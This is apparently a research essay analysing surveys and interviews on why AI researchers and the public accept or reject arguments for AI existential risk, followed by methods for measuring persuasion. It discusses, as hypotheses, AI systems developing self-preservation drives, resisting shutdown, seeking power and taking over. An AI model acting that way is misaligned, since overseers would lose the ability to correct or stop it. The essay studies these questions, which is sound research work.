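Respondents to Field's survey rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. Russell co-wrote a leading AI textbook, so this fits an earlier result by Gates, which Field cites, that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is more technical than philosophical and written by and for other machine-learning researchers. Such material may suit a campaigner who wants researchers to finish an article, but it won't necessarily change their beliefs, since Russell's text didn't clearly move its readers more than the other texts did.

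### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field thinks the disagreement comes from two views of what AI is. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

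This helps to explain how two intelligent people can misunderstand each other. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will take the claim that it will resist being switched off to describe a design fault that a competent engineer would remove, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will see resistance as something a capable system works out for itself. Another example of a dangerous goal may do little to persuade the first person, because she doubts that the system will have goals at all.

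The two pictures are probably less distinct than Field makes them sound. He found them by looking at which answers tended to go together, and counted even a fairly weak correlation of 0.25 as a link. Many people also mixed them. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a researcher may think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that her colleagues neglect it.

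### Familiarity with the arguments

Field reports in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Gates's second argument. But a table in the same paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which would leave 37% who knew at least something about it.

Both figures come from a five-point scale on which respondents could say that they had never heard of a concept, had heard of it, knew a little, knew a fair amount or knew it well. The 63% chose one of the two lowest answers, the 21% chose one of the two highest, and the remaining 16% knew a little. The abstract is therefore wrong, because 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, and at least 37% had heard of it. The same correction applies to Field's statement that 8% had heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to build AI that pursues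 what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Even by the corrected figure, most experts knew little about a central idea in the debate, and those who knew less were less worried. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

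Safety researchers account for some of this gap, since they know the vocabulary and almost unanimously reject the claim about the off switch. If all seven were in the familiar group, removing them would raise that group's agreement with the claim from 15% to a little over 20%. That is still roughly half the rate among everyone else, so profession doesn't explain the whole gap.

Causation could still run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, while people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to learn terms for controlling it. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could use his reasoning to argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work, but neither that inference nor Field's is safe.

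Gates's interviews offer somewhat better evidence, because everyone heard the same arguments whatever they had read before. Gates says in the discussion of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most interviewees hadn't heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead. Yet 30 of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. About 53% of those who hadn't heard of it called the argument valid, compared with about 63% of those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had heard of alignment were also more likely to agree with the argument about instrumental incentives.

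Researchers therefore don't seem to need years of reading to accept the argument, although it may help. AI Impacts' 2023 survey supports this, since researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. And some very well-informed people, such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, remain unpersuaded.

Only an experiment could properly establish whether familiarity causes worry or results from it, and it would have to expose people to more than five minutes of text. Researchers could use a waiting-list design, as in some medical trials. They would recruit 400 AI researchers, interview a random half immediately, and ask all 400 for their beliefs six months later, before interviewing the rest. If those already interviewed were more worried than those still waiting, familiarity would be the likely cause. The design would also provide a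 baseline for Gates's 51%.

### Which dangers researchers put first

A researcher who accepts an argument may still think a different danger matters more. In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who worked on AI safety and governance which scenarios for an existential catastrophe they thought most likely, and even this group disagreed considerably.

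AI researchers in general worry much less about badly set goals than about the spread of false information. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. The share was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and about 70% for growing inequality, authoritarian control of populations, and dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

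These answers are consistent with the same researchers' median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, though the two results would support very different headlines. False information is already common, so a person can be extremely concerned about it and also think something far worse has a real chance of happening.

The 272 specialists whose catastrophe forecasts appeared earlier were more worried about powerful systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 they expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Several of these match arguments on the AI Impacts list, especially catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics. The five-year limit excludes concerns about a later takeover.

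Researchers now also take seriously the automation of AI research, a danger that neither of Gates's arguments mentioned. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They largely agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. The 25 were not a random sample, and automation was the subject of the interviews, so the share naming this risk might be lower among ordinary conference authors.

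Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports on an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it wasn't plausible at all. Most still expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by several points even if the sample was fair.

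In the same poll, just 4% thought AGI was impossible. By comparison, 22% of Gates's interviewees in 2022 thought humanity would never develop it, and they were less likely to accept either of the two arguments. The samples and definitions differ, but that objection has very likely become less common. Interviewees also had other objections. Most of those who rejected at least one of the arguments already believed that AGI would arrive, and they trusted careful design, testing and human oversight.

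## Reasons people give in their own words

An open-ended question lets people give reasons that researchers didn't list. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a 2023 survey in which 1,101 Americans said whether they agreed with the statement on extinction and then briefly explained why. The organisation recruited them through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and didn't weight their answers to match the US population.

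The 342 people who disagreed made up about 31% of the sample. Lance Bush sorted their comments into themes, and David Moss then reviewed the sorting and coded the comments a second time. A comment could count under several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | Nuclear war and climate change are worse, or closer |
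| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments misusing AI are the real danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| AI will stay under control | 8.8% | It only does what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | It has no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
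| AI has no body | 0.6% | It couldn't do anything physical |

People whose answers fall under the largest theme didn't dispute that the risk exists. Many of them were reacting to the wording, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could still find that comparison unfair, and might well support rules to reduce the risk.

Only about 7% of the whole sample explicitly denied that AI would cause extinction. The other 93% did not necessarily believe it might, because Bush and Moss counted only what a comment stated outright. A comment such as "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have been counted under this theme.

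Many respondents thought they needn't worry about AI causing extinction simply because it couldn't do so in 2023. That conclusion needs at least two more premises, that AI won't become capable of it soon and that people could respond in time once it did. One respondent thought AI might deserve this level of concern "in a few years". Those years have passed, and AI agents can now do far more than rewrite information. Nobody seems to have followed up to ask whether such respondents changed their minds.

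Some comments about control were based on clear mistakes. One person thought chatbots' refusal to produce illegal or sexual content proved that companies control exactly what AI does. The researchers in Gates's interviews, by contrast, mostly trusted future design and testing.

Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). If age made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 in 370 surveys. Rethink Priorities explored several groups and themes, which makes chance findings more likely, but this gap would remain statistically significant after correcting for as many as 18 comparisons.

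### Why worried people are worried

Rethink Priorities did not code the comments from people who agreed with the statement, so there are no percentages for how many of them gave each reason. Many simply repeated that AI was risky and that people should take it seriously.

The nearest substitute is Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In June 2025, 57% of them rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high, and Pew asked these people for their main reason. The most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), for instance by making people lazy. The next most common were harm to accurate information (18%), doubts about whether people can control AI (17%) and the use of AI for crime and other bad ends (11%).

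About one American adult in ten raised the issue of control without prompting, though not all of them meant a machine takeover. Pew's example is a man in his sixties who expected the technology to advance faster than society could regulate it, which is close to the argument from speed. Pew asked about risks to society in general, so we can't infer from these answers why people fear extinction in particular.

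### One greatest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an even more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 researchers in the final dataset of *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), 3,718 wrote a reply.

The abstract reports that only 3% of researchers prioritise existential risks. The full table gives 3.4%, or about 126 people, which puts existential risk sixteenth on the list. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached 10.6%, because the answers were spread over about 50 categories.

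The question asked for one thing, but an answer could receive up to three codes, so the shares add up to about 137%. Some of the 126 people who make up the 3.4% may therefore have mentioned existential risk alongside another worry.

The related categories matter more. Alignment and control had 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and disempowerment 1.0%. One researcher who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was counted under disempowerment, although AI Impacts would call that an existential risk. Adding these four to the 3.4% gives 12%, or less if some answers had more than one of these codes. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

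Like many such surveys, this one had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 5.3% finished it. The survey also came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). Of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The share who worry may have grown if progress since then has convinced more researchers that AGI is inevitable.

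### How 3% and 10% can both be true

Researchers' median estimates of the risk in the AI Impacts surveys before and after this one were 5% and 10%. Those estimates can be consistent with this survey's result because the surveys asked different questions. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but worried more about something else, the median estimate would be 10%, and the share naming extinction as their main worry would be 0%.

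The answers are still in some tension. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million deaths on average, so a researcher who ranked her worries by expected harm would almost certainly put extinction first. Most people instead worry about what is close, what they see at work and what they might be able to change. Researchers may also not fully believe the number they gave when a survey asked for one. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and neither survey can separate the two.

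The framing of each question also influences the answer. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its framing. An open question avoids that problem, but if it asks for a single worry, it misses any danger that a respondent ranks second.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", and that policymakers should work on present risks instead of speculating about future ones. The first claim fits poorly with their finding that 51% of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable. The second doesn't follow from a ranking of worries, since a danger can deserve attention even if nobody ranks it first.

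The limit of one worry probably doesn't fully explain the low figure, though. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. People could raise as many concerns as they liked and averaged 2.3, but only 6.7% raised existential risk. These were active users talking to the company's own product, and the interviewer asked about their hopes first, so they may have been less worried than most people. Even so, many people seem to accept extinction as possible when asked, but few bring it up themselves.

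### The ten arguments without prompting

Some of the researchers' worries resemble arguments on the AI Impacts list. The table shows the closest match for each argument, though several matches are loose.

| Argument | Closest theme in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic tools | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Large impacts | General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
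| | Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human non-alignment | Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Powerful black boxes | Black box | 3.8% |
| Loss of control through inferiority | Lack of human oversight | 1.9% |
| | Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Loss of control through speed | Speed | 1.6% |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Geopolitics | 0.2% |
| Second species | None | |
| Expert opinion | None | |

Most of the people who worried about misuse probably weren't thinking of extinction, even though their answers make catastrophic tools look like the most common reason by a clear margin. Karanam found that few of them described a specific use. People who raised power concentration mostly meant the power of large companies, not the power to remake the world around an ideal.

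Competition, the second species argument and expert opinion hardly came up, partly because people were asked what worried them. People usually answer that question by naming a danger and leaving out their reasoning. One researcher's answer, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", could come from several different arguments. A remark like "Experts put the risk at 10%" wouldn't answer the question, because it isn't a worry. If people do rely on experts, the comments from those who agreed with the statement might show it, but Rethink Priorities never coded those comments.

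The second species argument may also appear in the responses, even though it has no category of its own. A South Korean software engineer told Anthropic that humanity "has never dealt with something smarter than itself", which is most of the argument. Specialists do raise takeover unprompted. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, many saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, though more of them disagreed with such standard views than the interviewer expected.

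An argument that people rarely think of may still persuade them when they hear it. The human non-alignment argument was among the three that raised p(doom) most in the AI Impacts poll, though that ranking may not be reliable. Hardly any researcher here expressed it in the form the list gives.

### Objections without percentages

Some interviewers collect reasons but deliberately don't count them. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who either doubted that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought their movement overrated AI safety. He recruited them online by asking for people who found the concern overblown. Because he selected them for disagreeing, the percentage who gave each reason would have meant very little. He also warns that the number of quotations under an objection doesn't show how many people held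 it.

The interviews are useful because they cover a wide range of views. One person had worked for years as a translator, a job people had long expected machines to take over, and still had to correct the machines' mistakes. Another thought civilisation would collapse before anyone could build AGI. Some thought alignment would be easy, while others thought it was impossible, including one who concluded that people could only set the system going and hope. A campaigner would need different replies about alignment for these two groups.

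Several interviewees objected to the people who make the arguments. They described a community whose members take their beliefs from a few admired thinkers and gain status from working on an important problem. One compared them to medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying. These objections may affect whether people listen to the arguments, though they have no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. A poll that offers ten arguments and their counterarguments would not record such objections.

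Others accepted that AI poses some risk but thought that enough talented people were already working on it, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. These views resemble the largest theme among Rethink Priorities' respondents, and they object to prioritizing AI risk more than to the arguments that it exists.

A few interviewees named the evidence they were waiting for. One wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong, and the Hugging Face break-in would now be a reasonable example. Another would believe that a rogue AI was as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal only after seeing a rogue AI destroy a city, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

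### Reasons that come after the belief

The main doubt about all these answers is that people may not know why they believe what they do. A man might dismiss AI risk because his friends laugh at it. When a survey asks him to explain, he looks for a sensible reason and writes about nuclear war. He isn't lying, but he found the reason after he formed the belief, so refuting it wouldn't change his mind. The problem applies equally to people who accept the risk and people who dismiss it. Moss raises it about his own results. Trötzmüller's interviewees raised it about believers, and one thought that believers use their intelligence to justify the work they already do.

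Moss also notes that a person may have several real reasons and mention only one. If someone answers that one, the others still support her belief. In an interview, this can look identical to coming up with a new reason on the spot. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees said that an AI would need a physical body, or agents who had one, to gain resources. Trötzmüller asked whether it couldn't hire someone over the internet. The interviewee agreed that it could, but said people would find out. The interviewee may have had this second reason all along or only thought of it then.

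An experiment could show how much stated reasons matter. Researchers would ask a few thousand sceptics for their p(doom) and their main reason for doubting the risk, then randomly assign each person to read a reply either to that reason or to someone else's. Someone who wrote that AI can only follow its programming might read about agents that broke out of a test, or about why preparations for a distant danger have to start early. If replies to people's own reasons raised p(doom) no more than replies to other people's, their beliefs would probably not depend on the reasons they gave.

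## Measuring how far an argument moves someone

Someone who calls an argument compelling may mean that it shows a catastrophe is possible or that it shows one is likely. One reader complained that the AI Impacts blog polls ran these together. Most disputes this reader had heard were about whether the risk was below 20% or above 50%, and a vote of "compelling" is consistent with both. In the reader's view, a risk below 20% would make AI a credible but unlikely threat that deserves hard work, while a risk above 50% might call for drastic measures soon.

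Researchers need a unit to measure how far an argument moves people. Percentage points can mislead, because someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 5% has changed her view far more than someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 54%, although both have moved four points.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

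odds = p / (1 − p).

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an argument is the factor by which it multiplies a person's odds. For someone who goes from 5% to 10%, it is

(0.10 / 0.90) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.1,

and for someone who goes from 50% to 55%, it is

(0.55 / 0.45) ÷ (0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 1.2.

The reason for using odds is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two people agree that a certain kind of safety failure is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. When they hear of such a failure, both should double their odds of catastrophe. The person who started at 5% should go to 9.5%, and the person who started at 50% should go to 67%.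 They have responded equally to the same evidence, although one moved by less than five percentage points and the other by almost seventeen.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so evidence of a given strength moves everyone the same distance along the scale. If the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

An argument differs slightly from a piece of evidence, because it may only draw attention to something a person already believed. The ratio still describes how far she moved, but whether she should have moved that far depends on the argument's soundness.

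Odds are also easy to get wrong. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a forum essay, counts the weak arguments for AI risk as one bit of evidence in total, and says this raises its author's estimate from 13% to 30%. A probability of 13% is odds of about 0.15, and one bit doubles that to 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. The author seems to have mistaken the odds for a probability. If even people who reason in bits can make this mistake, surveys should ask respondents for ordinary probabilities and leave the conversion to the researcher.

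### When the two scales disagree

Which of two arguments measures as more persuasive can depend on the choice of scale. In this invented example, each argument changes the view of one of two people and leaves the other's unchanged.

| | First person | Second person | Average rise in points | Average rise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 1% to 5% | 50% to 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Argument B | 1% to 1% | 50% to 56% | 3 | 0.2 |

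The shift in B is larger in percentage points, but the shift in A is much larger in log-odds. Both measures are valid, and the choice depends on the purpose. A government that weighs the cost of a safety rule against the expected number of deaths should use percentage points, because removing six points of risk is worth more than removing four. Someone who wants to know how strong people found the argument should use log-odds. A campaigner may care about neither if she needs people to cross some threshold. For example, if most people would support the rule once they put the risk above 3%, only the shift in A gains her a supporter.

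An average change in percentage points also doesn't show how strong an argument was. The real arguments in the AI Impacts poll raised p(doom) by about 1.3 points on average. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by 1.07 for someone who starts at 24%, but by 2.3 for someone who starts at 1%. The published average is consistent with either a weak effect on many people in the middle of the scale or a strong effect on a few near the bottom.

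Log-odds, however, magnify changes between small probabilities. Moving from 1% to 2% doubles a person's odds, just as moving from 50% to 67% does, but she may only have rounded differently. An answer of 0% is a bigger problem because its log-odds are minus infinity. To include the participant who went from 26% to 0%, a researcher would have to replace the zero with some small number. Using 0.5% would make his drop about 6 bits, while using 0.01% would make it almost 12. In a group of 45 readers, the first choice would lower the average by 0.14 bits and the second by 0.26, and the researcher couldn't tell from his answer which is right.

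Researchers can avoid this problem with a cruder summary that reports the share of people whose odds at least doubled and the share whose odds at least halved. A fall to 0% then counts as one person whose odds at least halved, whatever number replaces the zero.

### Questions that ask for an amount

Several kinds of question could reveal how much an argument matters to someone.

| Question | What it measures | Main difficulty |
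|---|---|---|
| How compelling is this, from 1 to 5? | A general impression | A four has no fixed meaning |
| What is your p(doom)? (asked before and after) | The change in belief | People may repeat their first answer |
| Did this make you more or less worried? | What people say about their own change | They may report how worried they are |
| What would your p(doom) be if this were the only argument you knew? | The belief the argument would support alone | It requires forgetting the others |
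| How many times more likely does this make a catastrophe? | The likelihood ratio | Few people think in ratios |
| How likely is each premise? | Where the person agrees and disagrees | The premises may not cover every route |

The fourth question comes from a discussion among readers of the AI Impacts list about how to show that the arguments warrant very different levels of concern. The proposal was to let voters choose between 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Most of these options are about a factor of ten apart, so a person can easily rate a weak argument at 0.1% without having to call it worthless.

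A survey needs a baseline to measure how far an argument moves someone. If a woman says that the second species argument alone would lead her to put the risk at 10%, it may have raised her estimate from 0.1% or from 9%. The survey could fix this by also asking what she would think if she had heard no arguments at all. Dividing her odds with the argument by her odds without it would give her likelihood ratio. The harder problem is that she has to imagine not knowing things she knows.

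Asking for the likelihood ratio directly is more natural in theory, but someone who replied to the proposal guessed that it was too hard to assign odds to such arguments. It might help to ask people to picture a hundred worlds in which advanced AI ends in catastrophe and a hundred in which it doesn't, and to say in how many of each the argument would look as good as it does now. Someone who says 80 and 40 has given a ratio of 2. Many people would probably find even this baffling, and a pilot with a few dozen respondents would show whether they understood it.

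### Estimates for each premise

A researcher can also ask for the probability of each premise and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in his report on power-seeking AI, estimating how likely each premise was to hold by 2070 if the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
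| Aligned agents are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that matter | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity loses its power entirely | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the premises, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%, with Nate Soares at the top.

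The method shows which premise an argument affects. If an article about training raised Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 60%, his total would go from 5.1% to 7.7%. An article about how poorly governments respond to emergencies might raise the fifth premise by the same amount, with the same result. A poll of p(doom) alone couldn't distinguish the two, but a campaigner would want to know which worry had grown.

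The usual objection is that multiplying the probabilities of the premises understates the risk. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one failed forecast proves little, Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People tend to forget this when they estimate all six probabilities at once.

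People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%, so slightly less confidence in each premise lowers the product a lot. The product covers only one route to disaster, so someone who rejects Carlsmith's third premise may still expect a catastrophe from engineered diseases.

Listing an argument's premises also has an advantage, because it makes people look at each step that a vivid story would hide. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* argues against trusting any argument that chains several uses of "therefore", because every extra step is another chance to be wrong. So it isn't obvious whether the product of the premises' probabilities or a single overall guess is closer to what a careful person should believe. A survey could at least measure the gap by asking a random half of its respondents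 for the probability of each premise and the other half for a single number. If the product came out at 5% and the single number at 15%, any study that used only one method would miss a large difference.

### Whether ratings predict persuasion

The rating is the simplest and most popular question in the table, and communication researchers have argued for years about whether it works. They call the rating perceived effectiveness and the change in people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour actual effectiveness. Defenders of the rating point out that people who rate a message highly also tend to be the ones who change.

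Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, argues in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) that such correlations cannot show whether the higher-rated message is the more persuasive one, which is what a campaigner needs to know. An example with invented numbers shows how such a correlation can exist even when the higher-rated message is less persuasive.

| Readers | Average rating | Average rise in p(doom) |
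|---|---|---|
| Message A, less impressed half | 2 | 0 points |
| Message A, more impressed half | 5 | 3 points |
| Message B, less impressed half | 1 | 1 point |
| Message B, more impressed half | 4 | 4 points |

Ratings and rises are strongly correlated across the four groups (0.8) because some people are more easily impressed than others, whichever message they read. Yet A has the higher average rating (3.5 against 2.5), and B has the larger average rise (2.5 points against 1.5). A campaigner who chose by rating would therefore pick the message that produces the smaller rise.

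An earlier paper, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), defends ratings as useful early in a campaign and where actual effects are difficult or impossible to measure. It leaves open whether the ratings are biased and what causes their link with actual effects. The defence is partly convincing for behaviour, since researchers might have to wait years to see who changes careers because of an argument. It is much less convincing for p(doom), which they can measure by adding one question to the same survey. In the AI Impacts poll, the text about music was among the best-rated and among the worst at raising p(doom), the kind of mismatch O'Keefe's argument allows for.

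Attitudes and intentions seem to predict behaviour better than ratings predict attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that holds for AI, the message that most changes what people intend to do will probably also change what they do. It is less clear that the result extends to p(doom), because wanting to write to a politician is close to writing to one, but a person can think extinction likely without having any particular action in mind.

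### Asking people whether they changed

Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) suggest that these voters were expressing their existing support for Moore rather than reporting a change in it. Psychologists call this response substitution.

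Graham and Coppock tested the idea with information that few respondents could have known beforehand. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and most Republicans said it made no difference. A randomised comparison between people who did and didn't read about the accusation showed nearly the reverse. Support among Republicans fell by two points on a seven-point scale. Support among Democrats hardly changed, presumably because they had never intended to vote for him.

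Over ten such experiments, with Democrats and Republicans analysed separately, answers to the question about change gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons. When people could state their level of support first, the share who reported any change fell by about 10 percentage points, as one would expect if many of them had been using the question about change to express their level of support.

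People asked whether something changed their view may instead report the view they hold, which is a serious problem for some of the results on AI. When 79% of Noah Wilson's readers said a text had made them more concerned, an unknown share may have meant only that they were concerned. The Institute for Family Studies asked whether a candidate's position on AI made people more or less likely to vote for that candidate, and a respondent who likes holding companies liable for harm to children could say "more likely" just to express approval. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the answers may still measure the wrong thing.

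Graham and Coppock recommend a counterfactual question instead. People first give their current opinion, then say what they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. Their answers pointed in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. According to the original article, none of those three errors involved an estimate clearly different from zero, but a later note, *Errata*, corrects this to two of the three. In the exception, the Cornish case, Democrats believed the accusation had lowered their support by half a point when its actual effect was close to zero. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, people's guesses differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain.

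So people are moderately good at imagining that they don't know one fact. The reader who wanted to know what each argument would justify alone was asking for something harder, because respondents would have to set aside nine other arguments and everything they had read about AI. Their answers might still be interesting as opinions about the arguments, but they would be poor evidence of what had moved them.

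The counterfactual question is most useful for events people already know about, because it's too late to measure their beliefs beforehand. *Counterfactual format* gives an example about confidence in vaccines before and after officials announced a pause. A pollster could similarly ask people for their p(doom), then ask what they would have said if they had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The answers would show how people think the news affected them. A randomised test on people who hadn't heard the news would be better, and according to Engagious there were plenty of them in August.

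### Demand effects and inattention

Asking for p(doom) before and after avoids response substitution but may create demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for these by repeating five well-known political experiments with over 12,000 people and telling a random part of the sample what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the hypothesis made no consistent difference to the results. Some participants were also offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. This increased one effect by 14 points on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many people take surveys for money, but had no detectable effect in the samples from a commercial survey company.

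In one study, people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment showed a somewhat larger effect in the next one, though chance could explain the difference. If the difference was real and arose entirely because people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, this bias would inflate a typical result by two to three points on a 100-point scale. That would hardly matter for most political experiments, but the average rise in the AI Impacts poll was only 1.3 points, smaller than the possible bias. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved people by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or about 7% of its range, so the bias is a less plausible explanation of their main result.

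Most of the five experiments showed each person one version of the material and asked for an opinion once. The reassuring result may not fully carry over to a study in which respondents give their p(doom), read an argument for alarm and immediately give their p(doom) again, because they can see what the study is about. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence from economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. For AI arguments, that would include a control text like the one about music, so that any wish to please the researcher affects both groups.

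*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the possibility that participants fail to help the researcher only because they haven't taken in what the researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson's data give this some support, because many people could not pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it.

Inattention would make the arguments look weaker than they are. If half the people in a poll skimmed past the argument and kept their old answer, an average rise of 1.3 points would mean an average rise of 2.6 points among those who read it. Researchers can check attention, but they should do it before anyone sees an argument, to keep the groups comparable.

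### The cost of asking twice

A respondent who has just typed 10% may feel some pressure to type 10% again after reading an argument. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this possibility the "opinion anchor". It would make every argument look weaker in a before-and-after poll than in a poll that asks only afterwards.

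Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six experiments. Effect sizes did not differ significantly, but the estimates were much more precise when they asked twice. Many political scientists followed their advice to ask twice. In a larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 people in total. Asking twice made effects about 20% smaller on average, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 29%. It also cut the standard error about in half, which would otherwise require about four times as many people.

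Asking twice usually gives a more accurate estimate than asking once, despite the bias it adds. If an argument raises p(doom) by 3 points and a poll that asks once has a standard error of 2 points, asking twice might give an estimate that is 0.6 points too low on average but has a standard error of only 1 point. The typical total error would fall from 2 points to about 1.2. When asking twice shrinks the measured effect by a fifth and halves the standard error, as it does here, asking once is more accurate only if the true effect is more than about four times the single-question standard error. In that case the single-question estimate is already fairly precise.

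If the 20% applied to AI arguments, the AI Impacts average of 1.3 points would correspond to about 1.6. That correction is much smaller than the uncertainty from the sample size. It also matters little that people answered the two questions within minutes of each other, because Jordan and colleagues found that putting more material between the questions made very little difference.

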